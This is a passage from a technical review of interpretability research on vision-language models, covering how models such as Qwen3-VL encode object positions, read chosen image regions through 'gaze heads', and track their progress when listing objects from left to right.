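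### Where the code for place comes from

A binding head can only pass on "panel 2" if the image tokens already encode their positions. Gandikota and colleagues didn't change the image encoder, so their experiments don't show whether the encoder or the backbone provides this positional information. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) compared the two, mainly in Qwen2-VL-7B. Their images showed three items in a row or a column, and a typical question asked for the colour of the square to the left of the green one.

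Linear probes trained on the connector's output could tell almost perfectly, on new images, whether a token over a square belonged to the left, middle or right square. More surprisingly, tokens over the blank background also carried information about the squares' positions. The probes consistently labelled tokens above and below the left square "left", and did the same for the other two squares, so each square had a vertical strip of tokens with its label.

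Cui and colleagues tested whether the backbone uses these strips by replacing strips from one image with strips from another. Suppose the first image shows red, green and blue squares from left to right, and the second has the red and blue squares exchanged. They put the second image's right-hand strip, which holds a red square that the encoder processed on the right, in the left-hand slots of the first image. They then put the second image's left-hand strip, which holds a blue square, in the right-hand slots. The backbone still receives red first and blue last, but the encoder's code now marks red as right and blue as left.

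When the researchers swapped the strips at the backbone's input or at any layer up to about 24, the model answered that the square to the left of the green one was blue. Swapping only the tokens over the squares did not reliably change the answer. The strips cover many more tokens than the squares (48 each against four, if the strips run the full height of the grid), but most of the extra tokens show blank background and differ mainly in position.

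The swap did not change the image tokens' row and column numbers in the backbone. When these numbers conflicted with the encoder's code, the model's answer matched the code.

The backbone can also build its own code for place when the encoder's is missing. To test this, Cui and colleagues replaced each square's tokens with those of a square of the same colour that had been alone in the middle of an image, and replaced the background with that of an empty image. Accuracy in Qwen2-VL-7B dropped from 100% to 60% for squares and to 43% for pictures of objects, where guessing gives 33%. Swapping only the squares' tokens then did change the answer, in layers 11 to 20, so the backbone had apparently written its own code onto the objects. The drop in accuracy may overstate how much the model normally needs the encoder's code, because the replacement tokens for all three objects carry the code for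 "middle", which misleads the model as well as depriving it of the correct positions.

On this dual account, the backbone's heads still do the matching, but in most of the models tested the location information they match against comes mainly from the encoder. A model may therefore confuse left and right because its encoder represented the layout badly, even if its binding heads work perfectly. An experiment that patches only the tokens over an object can also miss most of the location information. This is partly at odds with the key swap by Assouel and colleagues, which changed answers by editing only the objects' tokens. The difference may arise because they edited a range of late layers at once, after the model had computed the pointer, whereas Cui and colleagues replaced states one layer at a time.

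The balance between the two sources depends on the model. Cui and colleagues found that the encoder's code dominated in four of five models, with some exceptions for vertical arrangements in Gemma-3-4B. In Pixtral-12B, swapping strips worked only in layers 8 to 17 of the backbone, the same layers where the backbone's own code appeared in the test without the encoder's code. Pixtral also answered only 55 to 63% of the questions about synthetic images correctly, while the other four scored 96% or more.

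In Qwen3-VL-8B, swapping the strips in the connector's output had no effect, but swapping them from layer 1 of the backbone onwards did. The researchers attribute this to DeepStack, which feeds image features into the backbone at later points as well. Du and colleagues' recolouring test suggested that colour enters at the first point, so colour and position may enter this model at different points, though neither study tested both.

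### From strips to photographs

Strips and grids make the task easy because their panels are the same size, are separated by borders, and each hold one object with a one-word name. In a photograph, objects overlap and differ in size, and a user may need a phrase to identify one.

Gandikota and colleagues relaxed some of these conditions without searching for new heads. With shapes scattered over a blank canvas, patching the binding heads moved the pointer in 97.5% of cases and patching the relay heads in 95.5%. With the shapes drawn over photographs, the figures were 96.7% and 98.3%. The pointer is therefore not simply a panel number, and visual clutter doesn't disturb it. But the targets in the photographs were still white shapes with black outlines and a letter inside, which are very different from real objects partly hidden by others, such as a dog behind a table.

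When the researchers hid a panel's tokens from the text, the model usually moved on to another panel. On the canvas, the model still named a shape's letter in 100% of cases when they hid the tokens over that shape, and in 84.2% when they hid every token closer to it than to any other shape. Without borders, the encoder spreads an object's content far beyond its outline. A pointer to an object's region in a photograph may therefore lead to tokens that also describe neighbouring objects and hold only part of the object's own content.

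The success of patching also depends on the prompt's wording. When the prompt said "Look at the star" and then continued for two more sentences, patching the binding heads at the shape word worked in only 52% of cases. Patching them at the later tokens of the question as well raised this to 87%. The same heads were involved, but they acted across more of the text than the single word patched in the original design.

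Cui and colleagues went furthest towards natural scenes. They took photographs from COCO and asked, for example, whether a dog was to the left or the right of a newspaper. A model had to answer correctly with the options in both orders, which guessing would achieve a quarter of the time. The researchers then strengthened the encoder's code by adding the probes' directions to every image token:

new token = token + α₁ · probe₁ + α₂ · probe₂ + …

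Each probe is a direction for one location, such as "left", and α sets how strongly it is added. The same directions are added to every token, so the method doesn't require the objects' locations. With the same α for every question, accuracy rose from 60% to 77% in Qwen2-VL-2B and from 53% to 65% in Gemma-3-4B. Random directions gave 65% and 56%, respectively.

The paper's main figure, up to 55% of errors corrected, comes from using the best strength for each question, chosen with knowledge of the right answer. On errors not used to choose the strength, the method corrected 18 of 52 in Qwen2-VL-2B and 15 of 62 in Gemma-3-4B, while random directions corrected nine and seven. The accuracy figures also depend on the assumption that previously correct answers stay correct. The encoder's code for place seems to matter in photographs, but the effect is smaller than the 55% figure suggests. Qwen2-VL-7B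 made only 11 errors on its 279 questions, too few to show whether the same holds for larger models.

All these questions name the object or objects that the model has to find. "Describe this image" names none, so the binding heads have no named object to match. The caption task of Assouel and colleagues is closer to free description, because the model has to infer the location from what the text has already covered. An open description has no earlier text when the model selects the first object, and none of these experiments tests how the model finds that first location.

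## How attention heads read the chosen region

After the model chooses a region to describe, it must collect the region's content from the image tokens. Gandikota and Bau found attention heads in Qwen3-VL-8B that attend to whichever region the model is describing, and named them gaze heads. Steering these heads makes the model describe a different region, but the model can often answer without them.

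To pick gaze heads, Gandikota and Bau ranked attention heads by where they attend and kept 100. In a later paper, Gandikota and colleagues ranked heads by how much they change the answer and kept 32.

### The gaze score

Gandikota and Bau showed the model 500 strips of six comic panels and asked what was happening in the first panel from the left, then the second, and so on. For each question, they recorded how much attention each head gave to each panel from the last token of the prompt. A head's gaze score is the average weight it puts on the panel in question:

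gaze score = (A₁₁ + A₂₂ + … + A₆₆) / 6

Here A₃₃, for instance, is the total weight on the image tokens of panel 3 when the question is about panel 3.

The score uses raw weights, so a head that attends mostly to text scores low. Suppose one head puts 0.01 of its weight on the image, all of it on the right panel, while another puts 0.60 on the right panel and 0.20 on the other five. They score 0.01 and 0.60. If the weights within the image were rescaled to sum to one, they would score 1.00 and 0.75, ranking the first head higher even though it puts almost no weight on the image.

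A head that attends to the same places whatever the question can't score above 1/6, or about 0.17, because its weights on the six panels can't add up to more than one. A higher score means the head shifts its attention with the question. Most of the model's 1,152 heads scored 0.05 or less, but a few scored above 0.5. The 100 highest-scoring heads were mostly in layers 20 to 28.

The questions in this search named a panel, but the same heads' attention also moved from panel to panel as the model narrated a whole strip. Plotted against the written words, their attention forms a staircase with one step per panel. A hundred random heads showed no such steps. The pattern appeared in all four Qwen3-VL models tested, from 2B to 32B. In a photograph, which has no panels, the heads' attention was at the upper left when the model described an easel, in the centre for a plant and at the upper right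 for a globe.

### Steering the description

The staircase is only a correlation, so Gandikota and Bau tested whether changing these heads' attention changes the answer. They asked, "What is the main action or event happening in this comic strip?", and steered the 100 heads towards one panel at a time. In each head, they added a number δ to the attention scores of that panel's image tokens and subtracted δ from the other panels' scores.

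If a head gives a weight of 0.50 to text, 0.10 to the chosen panel and 0.40 to the other panels, setting δ = 1 changes these weights to 0.54, 0.30 and 0.16. With δ = 10, the chosen panel gets more than 0.999. The researchers did not change the scores of text tokens, but the text also loses nearly all its weight at δ = 10 because the weights must sum to one.

The test used 500 new strips with each panel as the target in turn, which gave 3,000 answers. The answer matched the target panel in 33.2% of cases with δ = 1, 79.8% with δ = 10 and 83.1% with a practically infinite δ, compared with 16.7% expected from guessing. For one strip, the model normally answered that a dog goes on a camping adventure lasting several days. When steered to the second panel, it answered that a person was paddling a boat, and when steered to the fourth, that a dog was chasing butterflies.

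Steering 100 random heads from layers 20 to 35 gave 14.6%. Steering all 1,152 heads gave 0.9%, because the output became incoherent. This probably happened because no head can attend to the text with such a large δ.

The number of heads also matters. Five heads moved the answer to the chosen panel in 36.0% of cases, 100 heads in 83.1%, and 200 heads in 73.0%. The researchers found the peak at 100 heads using the same strips that gave the 83.1% figure, so that figure may be slightly too high for new strips. Other wordings of the question gave between about 60% and 80%.

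One control weakens the case that only gaze heads can steer the answer. When the researchers drew the random heads from the lower half of the gaze ranking instead of from layers 20 to 35, steering worked in 38.6% of cases, more than twice the chance rate. Heads that don't normally track the description can evidently still influence the answer when forced to attend to a panel, so successful steering doesn't prove that a head influences the answer this way without intervention.

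### Switching during writing, and photographs

The heads can also redirect a description partway through. Gandikota and Bau had the model narrate a strip in 300 tokens and switched the target panel every 50 tokens, in a random order that put no panel in its usual place. The rank correlation between this order and the order in which the text described the panels was 0.87, where 1 means the orders are identical and about 0 means they are unrelated.

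The model kept numbering its panels "1, 2, 3" while describing the panels the researchers had steered it to. The numbering seems to depend on the text already written, while the content depends on the gaze heads. Steering also reduced the quality of the narration, and one published example repeats the same sentences about an attic and a treasure chest.

For photographs, the researchers steered the same 100 heads to the bounding box of one object in a COCO image and asked the model for the main object "in this part of the image". They tested 23,452 objects.

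| Object size | Gaze heads steered | Random heads steered |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 80.3% | 36.6% |
| Medium | 76.2% | 19.4% |
| Small | 61.7% | 18.6% |
| All | 76.5% | 25.9% |

The random heads probably did better on large objects because the model would often have named a large object anyway. The test also excluded boxes under 750 pixels in area, which removed about four fifths of the small objects. The remaining small boxes covered no more area than a single image token.

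### What the judge can get wrong

All these figures depend on another language model, Claude Sonnet, which identified what each answer described. For the strips, it was given all six panels and picked the one that best fitted the answer. This choice should usually have been easy, because the image generator that made the panels was instructed to make every scene different.

The scoring rules affect the controls more than the gaze heads. Incoherent answers and answers almost identical to the unsteered one counted as misses without reaching the judge. Heads with no effect on the answer would therefore score close to zero, not 16.7%, so the low scores of the random heads are less informative than they appear.

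For the photographs, the judge knew which object was the target and could accept synonyms, so leniency could have raised the scores for both sets of heads. The judge's instructions mattered in the switching test, where the rank correlation dropped from 0.87 to 0.59 when a judge that did not know the steering order identified the panel in each 50-token segment. The steered text still matched the planned panel in 71.1% of segments, compared with 16.4% for random heads, so the effect is real but less exact than the 0.87 correlation suggests.

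### Image heads and localization heads

Earlier studies picked out image-reading heads in other ways. *MaskCD* (Deng and Yang, 2025) defined "image heads" as those that put most of their attention weight on the image, wherever in the image it falls. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, between 192 and 506 of the 1,024 heads qualified, depending on the threshold.

Deng and Yang used them to reduce invented objects. At each word, they ran the model once normally and once with the image heads' output set to zero, then combined the two scores:

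new score = (1 + α) · normal score − α · score without image heads

In the earlier example of the table set with a plate and a fork, "knife" scores 3 with or without the image because its score comes from the preceding words alone. "Napkin" scores 2.5 with the image and 1 without it. With α = 1, "knife" stays at 3 and "napkin" rises to 4, so the model writes "napkin", which is in the image.

The share of LLaVA's captions that mentioned an absent object fell from 50.2% to 40.6%. In Qwen-VL-7B, the share fell from 50.8% to 12.4%, but recall, calculated from the reported precision and F1, also fell from about 58% to 50%. The model seems to have made fewer errors partly because it named fewer objects.

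Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads*, added a second condition, that the attention must form a compact patch. They marked every image token with above-average weight, grouped neighbouring marked tokens into clusters and computed the spatial entropy:

H = −Σ Pᵢ log Pᵢ

Pᵢ is cluster i's share of the marked tokens. A single cluster gives an entropy of 0, and two equal clusters give 0.69. The heads that most often had low entropy across 1,000 descriptions of objects are called localization heads. Adding up the attention maps of three of them was enough to draw a box around a described object without further training. On one standard test, this gave 86.5% accuracy with LLaVA-1.5-7B, close to the 87.0% of a 7B model trained specially for the task.

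Gandikota and Bau ranked the heads of Qwen3-VL-8B by each of the three criteria and steered each set the same way. The table shows how often the answer moved to the chosen panel.

| Heads steered | Gaze heads | Image heads | Localization heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45.3% | 10.0% | 24.3% | 9.8% |
| 50 | 63.2% | 36.2% | 41.7% | 15.7% |
| 100 | 83.1% | 69.0% | 60.2% | 14.6% |
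| 200 | 73.0% | 58.2% | 58.8% | 13.5% |

The gaze score is most useful for finding a small set of heads. The top ten gaze heads include none of the top ten image heads and only one of the top ten localization heads. When each set is expanded to 100 heads, the sets overlap more, but only 13 heads are in all three. A head can attend strongly to the image, or to a compact part of it, without following the description.

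### Heads found by patching

The task with letters inside shapes needs no judge, because each possible effect of a patch produces a different letter. Gandikota and colleagues used it to search for the heads that act on the pointer, which by then has reached the colon where the model produces its answer. In the target run of the earlier example, the model looks for the star in panel 2 and answers B. In the source run, the pointer is to panel 4, which contains an H in the target's strip.

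The researchers copied one head's query at a time from the source run at the colon and ranked the heads by how far this moved the answer towards H. The top 32 heads were all in layers 19 to 34, and copying their queries together produced H in 74.0% of cases. When these heads kept their own queries and keys but read the image values of the source's strip, the model gave the letter in panel 2 of that strip, a W, in 93.7% of cases. When they read the source's image keys instead of its values, the answer stayed at B in 93.2% of cases.

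The query therefore contains the pointer, the keys match it to a position in the image, and the values supply the letter. In the binding heads that compute the pointer, by contrast, the image values contained only a position. The pointer seems to act almost entirely through these 32 letter-reading heads. When the researchers moved the pointer but kept the 32 heads' queries at their original values, the model still answered B in 98.4% of cases.

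Of the 32 heads, 23 are among the 100 that Gandikota and Bau had identified by measuring attention to comic panels. Gandikota and colleagues also computed the gaze score on the letter task to separate the effect of the method from that of the task.

| Heads | Queries copied: answer H | Image values copied: answer W |
|---|---|---|
| 32 found by patching | 74.0% | 93.7% |
| Top 100 by gaze score on comics | 64.2% | 50.0% |
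| Top 32 by gaze score on letters | 63.3% | 64.8% |
| Top 100 by gaze score on letters | 65.3% | 93.4% |
| 32 random heads | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On the same task and with the same number of heads, patching finds a more effective set than the gaze score does. But part of patching's advantage over the original 100 heads comes from the task, since measuring the gaze score on letters raised the result for image values from 50.0% to 93.4%.

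The 32 heads are specialised. When the panels held three-letter words and the model had to write the word, copying image values through these heads transferred the whole word in 1.4% of cases. With small drawn objects, copying their outputs transferred the object in 9.8% of cases, while copying the outputs of 32 heads found on that task transferred it in 86.1%. The two sets share 14 heads. Steering descriptions of comic panels takes a larger set, possibly because describing a panel draws on many kinds of content.

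### Sufficient but not necessary

Gandikota and colleagues tested whether the 32 heads were sufficient, meaning the model could produce the answer with those heads alone, and whether they were necessary, meaning the model failed without them.

The first test blocked all attention to the image except at the shape word, which the model needs to find the right panel, and in the 32 heads at the colon. The model kept its right answer in 95.1% of cases, compared with 4.8% when 32 random heads could attend to the image instead. The original 32 heads are therefore enough to read the letter once the model has the pointer.

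Blocking them was far less damaging than this might suggest:

| What could not attend to the image | Right answer kept |
|---|---|
| The 32 heads at the colon | 88.2% |
| Every head at the colon | 98.5% |
| The tokens between the shape word and the colon | 96.4% |
| Those tokens and the 32 heads at the colon | 2.6% |

The tokens between the shape word and the colon are a question mark, some formatting markers and the word "Answer". Because they come after the shape word, they can use its pointer to read the B from the image before the model reaches the colon, which can then take the letter from them. The answer disappears only when both routes are blocked. It is unclear why blocking 32 heads at the colon did more harm than blocking all of them.

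Unblocked formatting markers may likewise explain why cutting the answer off from the question did little damage in Salazar and colleagues' experiments.

The model depends even less on the 100 heads from the comic strips. On the letter task, it lost only 1.4% of its answers when these heads were blocked from the image at the colon. The steering tests could not have shown this because they never removed the heads' access to the image. It is still unknown whether a long description depends more on its gaze heads than a one-letter answer does, since earlier words in the description could also serve as a second route.

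How much a model needs its gaze heads also depends on its size. Blocking Qwen3-VL-2B's own 16 gaze heads left only 25.5% of its answers intact, while the 4B model kept 95.5% and the 32B model kept 100%. The smallest model seems to have no other good way to do this task.

### From a concept to a word

The output of the gaze heads depends mainly on what is in the image, not on the language of the question, so these heads don't have to supply the finished word. Gandikota and colleagues showed Qwen3-VL-8B coloured shapes and asked for the shape of one of them in English, German, French or Chinese. They added up the outputs of the 32 gaze heads and compared the sums by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. The similarity was 0.95 when the image was the same and the languages differed, and 0.50 when the language was the same and the images differed.

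The researchers confirmed this by copying the outputs of the gaze heads from one run (the source) into another (the target). For example, when the source run had a French question about a circle and the target run had a German question about a star, the model typically answered "Kreis", German for circle. Across all language pairs, it gave the source's shape in the target's language in 82.0% of cases and never switched language.

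Copying the outputs of another 16 heads, the language heads in layers 19 to 35, changed the language of the answer but kept the shape in 95.3% of cases. For example, the German answer for "star" would become the French "étoile". The rate fell to 0.9% when the researchers held the last three feed-forward networks at their original values. These networks seem to combine the shape with the language and produce the word.

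The same step can translate a concept that did not come from the image. When the researchers added the vocabulary direction for an unrelated English noun at layer 26, the model wrote that noun in the question's language in 74.6% of cases. When they added it after the language heads had acted, the model usually wrote it in English.

Gandikota and colleagues conclude that the gaze heads return a concept rather than a word. The evidence shows that the heads' output hardly depends on the question's language, but it doesn't show that the output is independent of language altogether. The logit lens gave the shape's English name for every German question and 84.2% of French ones, and its Chinese name for the remaining French questions. The heads may use a representation closest to the languages the model knows best.

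In some cases, information about which language to answer in also travels outside the language heads. Setting these heads' output to zero turned 99.6% of German answers and 88.4% of French ones into English, but no Chinese ones. Concept and language were harder to separate in the 2B model, where copying the language heads' outputs brought over the source's own word in 55.7% of cases.

On COCO photographs, setting the language heads to their average output for English turned 96.5% of non-English answers into English. The translation step therefore applies to photographs as well as drawn shapes.

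### Models in which steering fails

Gandikota and Bau repeated their search and steering test in other models. The table shows the best result for each model and how its developers treated the image encoder during training on images and text.

| Model | Image encoder | Heads steered | Gaze heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Trained | 100 | 83.1% | 14.6% |
| Ovis1.5-8B | Trained | 100 | 68.7% | 13.0% |
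| Qwen2-VL-7B | Trained | 90 | 66.2% | 0.0% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Trained | 140 | 62.7% | 31.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | Frozen | 160 | 39.0% | 13.8% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | Frozen | 100 | 35.3% | 26.7% |
| Bunny-3B | Frozen | 10 | 8.3% | 0.0% |

The other Qwen3-VL models reached 68.6% (2B), 72.9% (4B) and 70.2% (32B). Larger models needed more heads, from ten in the 2B model to 500 in the 32B model.

The split suggests that gaze heads may form only when developers train the encoder together with the backbone. A frozen encoder may produce image tokens that are too similar across panels for a few heads to select the right ones. Ovis and Bunny are the closest comparison because both use the same type of SigLIP encoder. Only Ovis's developers trained it further, and steering worked only in Ovis. Bunny's size probably doesn't explain its failure, since the small InternVL3.5-2B reached 64.0%.

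But the two models also have different language backbones, and the frozen encoders in the comparison often work at lower resolution. Several models' standard processing would have cropped the wide strips to about one panel, so the researchers squashed each strip into a square. This left about four columns of image tokens per panel in LLaVA-1.5. Squashing alone can't explain the split, because InternVL3.5 had only two or three columns per panel and still did well.

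LLaVA does have heads that attend to the right place, since Kang and colleagues' localization heads located described objects in LLaVA-1.5 with high accuracy. But they specified each object by description, whereas the gaze score uses prompts that specify a panel by number. LLaVA may be worse at counting panels, in which case the search would pick the wrong heads. Steering LLaVA's localization heads would help check this, but Gandikota and Bau steered that type of head only in Qwen3-VL-8B.

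One could test the hypothesis directly by training the same model twice, once with the encoder frozen and once with it unfrozen, and then repeating the search and the steering on both versions. Gandikota and Bau leave that experiment to future work.

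## How the order of mention is set

The gaze heads read whichever region the model has selected, so the order of mention depends on how the model selects each region in turn. In simple layouts, this order is very regular, and the models tested start at the left or upper left. Experiments with lists have traced how a model finds each item after the first.

### Raster order and left-first descriptions

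Assouel and colleagues gave Qwen2-VL-7B images of four objects in a two-by-two grid with the prompt "The four objects present in this image are 1.A", which doesn't specify an order. In every image, the model followed raster order, naming the two objects in the top row from left to right and then the two below them. The researchers also tested the same objects in every possible arrangement, so a preference for certain colours can't explain the result. The order varied more in irregular layouts, although the model still tended towards raster order.

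The order of mention depended on the position encoded in the image tokens. When the researchers edited the tokens' keys so that a different object carried the code for the upper-left position, the model named a different object first in 100% of cases. The tokens stayed in the same place in the input sequence, so their order there did not directly determine which object came first.

Chaudhary, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Spatial Attention Bias in Vision-Language Models*, found a similar preference with photographs. They joined 50 pairs of equal-sized pictures side by side, with one object in each picture. They also flipped each joined image horizontally to put the other object on the left. When asked to "Describe the image", Qwen2.5-VL-7B began with the left-hand picture in 97% of cases. If it had always begun with the more interesting object, the figure would have been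 50%.

The abstract presents the 97% as a result across architectures, but only two models received this neutral prompt: Qwen2.5-VL-7B and AIN, a model fine-tuned for Arabic. The other tests asked each model to describe the image from left to right and then from right to left, and compared the number of characters:

difference = length of left-to-right answer − length of right-to-left answer

InternVL2-8B wrote 473 more characters on average when it described the pictures from left to right. The gap shrank to 34 characters when the prompt asked for a structured answer with a separate field for each picture. These figures measure how much the model writes under each instruction, not which object it mentions first or how much of the text concerns the left-hand picture.

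On dense screenshots, such as news feeds and inboxes, the preference reversed in some models. GPT-5 Nano's average difference went from +3 characters on the object pictures to −180, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's went from +43 to −34. This reversal is also only in length. Qwen2.5-VL-7B often began with the left-hand screenshot even when prompted to go from right to left.

### Possible causes of the left-first preference

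The causal mask is one possible reason why the model mentions left-hand objects first. Within each row of the image, it lets content spread to tokens on the right but not to those on the left. Gandikota and colleagues found signs of this spread in strips where several panels held the requested shape. When they hid the panel that should have come second in the list, Qwen3-VL-8B moved on to the next suitable panel in 84.8% of cases, compared with only 43.6% when they hid the one that should have come first. They think the leftmost panel was harder to hide because the tokens of later panels also carried its content. This spread could make left-hand objects easier to find, but the experiment doesn't show that the model mentions them first for this reason.

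Position encoding is another possible cause. Chaudhary and colleagues cite earlier work that attributed inconsistent answers about the same content in different places to unbalanced position encoding, but that work did not examine order of mention. The simplest explanation of this kind, that models prefer nearby tokens, also predicts the opposite of the observed order. In Qwen2-VL's numbering, the text after a wide image continues from the highest column number, so the right-hand picture is closer to the text than the left-hand one and would be favoured.

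In most of the models that Cui and colleagues tested, the image encoder supplied most of the encoding of position. But an encoding that distinguishes left from right doesn't determine where a description begins, as the small encoder that Yamamoto and colleagues studied illustrates.

The preference could also come from the captions in the training data. If annotators usually start on the left, a model will learn to do the same. Chaudhary and colleagues examined the annotation guidelines of two large datasets, PixMo and Visual Genome, and found no instruction to go from left to right. PixMo's annotators were told to begin with the most salient objects, and Visual Genome's guidelines emphasise prominent elements. Yet an annotator who sees two equally prominent objects may start with the left one from habit. Because the model learned from the captions and not the guidelines, someone would have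 to analyse the annotations themselves, as the researchers acknowledge.

Chaudhary and colleagues also argue against reading direction as the main cause, because AIN began with the left-hand picture in 97% of cases too. But, as they acknowledge, AIN's developers fine-tuned an existing model, which may already have had the preference. A more basic problem is that a language model receives Arabic text in reading order, so the token sequence doesn't show that the script runs from right to left on the page. Fine-tuning would teach the model to start on the right only if the Arabic captions did so, and captions translated from English would probably keep the English order. The prompt quoted in the paper is also in English.

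Chaudhary and colleagues suggest testing the architectural explanation directly by changing the position embeddings or the order of the patches. Researchers could also train a small model on mirrored images with the original captions. This model should start on the right if the preference comes from the captions, and still on the left if it comes from the architecture.

The architecture can at most set a default order of mention, because models can follow other orders. When Gandikota and Bau specified the order for six comic panels in the prompt, Qwen3-VL-8B followed all 720 possible orders perfectly. It is at least as plausible that models learn the default from captions as that the architecture causes it, but neither has been shown.

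### Why the model has to recompute its progress

After mentioning an object, the model needs some record of its progress so that it doesn't mention the same object again. The image tokens are fixed by then, so Gandikota and colleagues looked for this record in the text tokens of Qwen3-VL-8B.

A transformer can pass a running record from one answer to the next for only a limited number of updates, though this would be the obvious design. Later tokens can use what a token computes at one layer only from the next layer on, so each update needs at least one more layer. If the first answer's record is ready at layer 20, the second answer could update it at layer 21 at the earliest, the third at layer 22, and so on. A model with 36 layers would have none left after about 15 updates.

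Writing an answer avoids this limit because the model feeds the new token back into its first layer. It can then use the same layers at every step to compute its progress from the answers it has written.

To study this record, the researchers extended their letter task to strips of six panels, with the requested shape in several of them. They asked "What is the letter inside each star?", and the model listed the letters from left to right, separated by commas. The model chooses each new letter at the comma before it, so the record should be available at that comma.

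The researchers copied the residual stream at a comma from a run that had written one letter into a run that had not written anything yet. The second run used a different shape and different letters, but its first matching panel was in the same position as the panel the first run had just answered from. With the comma's state from layer 20, the second run skipped that panel and gave the letter from its second matching panel in 91.0% of cases. The comma must therefore carry information about progress that doesn't depend on the particular shape or letter.

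### A count, a set or a place

The record could take at least three forms. After two answers, it could be a count ("two done"), a set ("panels 2 and 4 done") or a place ("done up to panel 4"). Gandikota and colleagues designed pairs of strips in which each form leads to a different letter. This invented pair follows their rules:

| Run | Question | Panel 1 | Panel 2 | Panel 3 | Panel 4 | Panel 5 | Panel 6 |
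|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Each star | Circle, V | Star, G | Square, W | Star, N | Star, K | Diamond, A |
| Target | Each heart | Heart, B | Heart, M | Heart, R | Circle, F | Square, H | Heart, P |

In the source run, the model has already written "G, N," from panels 2 and 4. In the target run, it has written nothing, so it would normally write B first. The researchers copied the model's state at the last comma in the source run into the target run at the colon, where the model produces its first letter.

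| What the copied state carries | What the target does | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| A count, "two done" | Skips two hearts | R |
| A set, "panels 2 and 4 done" | Takes the first heart outside those panels | B |
| A place, "done up to panel 4" | Takes the first heart after panel 4 | P |

The target gave the answer corresponding to P in 98.4% of cases with the state from layer 20 and in 97.6% with the state from layer 21. It gave the answer corresponding to B in at most 1.2% of cases. So the comma encodes a place at these layers, which the researchers call the cursor.

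Up to layer 7, the target usually skipped one heart and answered M, as if the comma meant only that one letter had been written. At layers 13 to 18, it answered R in 78 to 91% of cases, so the model counts the written letters before it forms the cursor.

The researchers could also set the cursor without a source run. They averaged the comma's residual stream over many images in which the list had reached panel p, then subtracted the average over all panels:

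dₚ = mₚ − m

Here mₚ is the average for panel p, m is the average over all six panels, and dₚ is the direction that represents "done up to panel p". Adding dₚ to the colon of an image with no letters written did nothing, because the colon lacked the general state of a comma. The researchers therefore also added c, the average difference between a comma and a colon:

new state = colon state + c + dₚ

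With this sum, the model started at the first matching panel after p in 96 to 98% of images, depending on p. With a random direction instead of dₚ, it did so in 9 to 63%.

The directions span five dimensions, and the researchers describe the cursor as a five-dimensional code. That number is partly a result of the test's design, because six directions that add up to zero can span at most five dimensions. A test with more panels might find more dimensions.

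### How the last answer sets the cursor

A written letter such as "N" doesn't identify the panel it came from, so the model has to match the letter to its panel. It does this at the token for the written letter, largely using the binding heads, the same heads that match a requested shape to its place in the image.

Gandikota and colleagues tested this in lists where the requested shape was in panels 1, 3, 4 and 6 and the model had already written the letters from panels 1 and 3. They made a second image with the letters in panels 3 and 4 swapped. At the last written letter, they patched the 16 binding heads with keys from the second image. This should make the heads locate that letter in panel 4 and move the cursor one panel too far. In 84.2% of cases, the model skipped panel 4 and gave the letter from panel 6. Patching random heads never had this effect. Patching the binding heads at the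 first written letter instead left the answer unchanged in at least 96.4% of cases, so the cursor depends on the last letter written.

After writing a panel's letter, the model treats the panel as already listed, rather than the letter. When the next matching panel contained the same letter, the model correctly wrote it again in 95.8% of lists.

At the comma, the model can get the location of its last answer, a letter, either from the letter's token or directly from the image. Blocking only the letter's token from the image left 91.4% of next answers unchanged, and blocking only the comma's token left 98.6% unchanged. Blocking both left just 18.2% unchanged.

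### How the model selects the next region

Once the cursor is in place, the model still has to choose one of the remaining panels. To see how it chooses, the researchers wrote some letters into the answer out of order and let the model continue. The strip had four matching panels, numbered here from left to right, counting only the matches.

| Matches already written | What the model wrote next |
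|---|---|
| Second | Third in 92.8% of lists, first in 2.6% |
| Third | Fourth in 64.4%, second in 34.4% |
| Third, then first | Second in 95.6% |
| Second, then first | Third in 87.2% |

The researchers summarise the rule as taking the nearest unwritten panel after the cursor, with a preference for the right. This is only a tendency, because when just the third match had been written, the model went back to the second in about a third of lists. In the last row, after "second, then first", the cursor is at the first match and the nearest panel to its right is the second, but the model usually skips it, so the text tokens must also retain some information about earlier answers. When the last comma could not attend to the letter from the second match, the model wrote that letter again in 52.8% of cases.

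The model selects the next panel in layers 20 to 25. At layer 20, the 32 gaze heads found by patching gave the next panel 22.3% of their attention to the image, about the same as the 23.0% they gave each of the other matching panels. By layer 23, the next panel received 61.9% and each of the others 7.4%. The researchers could not find a small group of heads responsible for the choice. Disabling up to 64 of the highest-ranked heads left the next letter unchanged in at least 87.1% of cases, so the selection seems to be spread over many heads.

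The record also affects whether the model uses what the gaze heads select. When Gandikota and colleagues changed the gaze heads' queries to point to a matching panel whose letter the model had not yet written, the model gave that letter in 88.2% of cases. When they pointed the heads to a panel whose letter it had already written, it gave that letter in 0.6% of cases. Stopping the comma from attending to the written letter raised this figure to 97.6%.

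Assouel and colleagues found individual heads in Qwen2-VL-7B that seem to prepare the choice of the next object. While the caption described one object, a head in layer 17 attended mostly to the next object in raster order. Another, in layer 19, returned to the first object in raster order that the caption had not yet described. These attention patterns don't show that either head affects the order.

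### When the list stops

After each letter, the model writes either a comma or the marker that ends its answer. Gandikota and colleagues found 64 attention heads that influence this decision. Copying these heads' outputs from an unfinished list into a finished one made the model continue the list in 100.0% of cases, and copying them the other way made it stop early in 96.8%.

Blocking attention had a more one-sided effect in this task, making lists too long but not too short. When later tokens could not attend to the word for the requested shape, the model continued a finished list in 99.8% of cases, adding other letters from the image. It never ended an unfinished list early, whichever path the researchers blocked.

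The image affects when the model stops only if the question leaves the number of answers open. When the researchers asked for a single letter, the model stopped after one letter in every run, regardless of which attention they blocked.

### Reading in the opposite direction

The cursor marks a place, but the order of mention also depends on the direction in which the model continues. When Gandikota and colleagues added "List them from right to left" to the question, the model selected the next panel to the left of the cursor instead. Sixteen attention heads in layers 18 to 23 read this instruction. When the researchers blocked these heads' attention to it, the list returned to left-to-right order in 98.4% of cases. When they blocked every other head's attention to it instead, the list stayed in right-to-left order, also in 98.4% of cases.

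Gandikota and Bau found a way to reverse the order without an instruction in the prompt. They put a letter on each of six comic panels and asked for the letter on a given panel, with and without the words "Read the comic in reverse". For each layer, they averaged the residual stream before the answer over 500 strips and took the difference:

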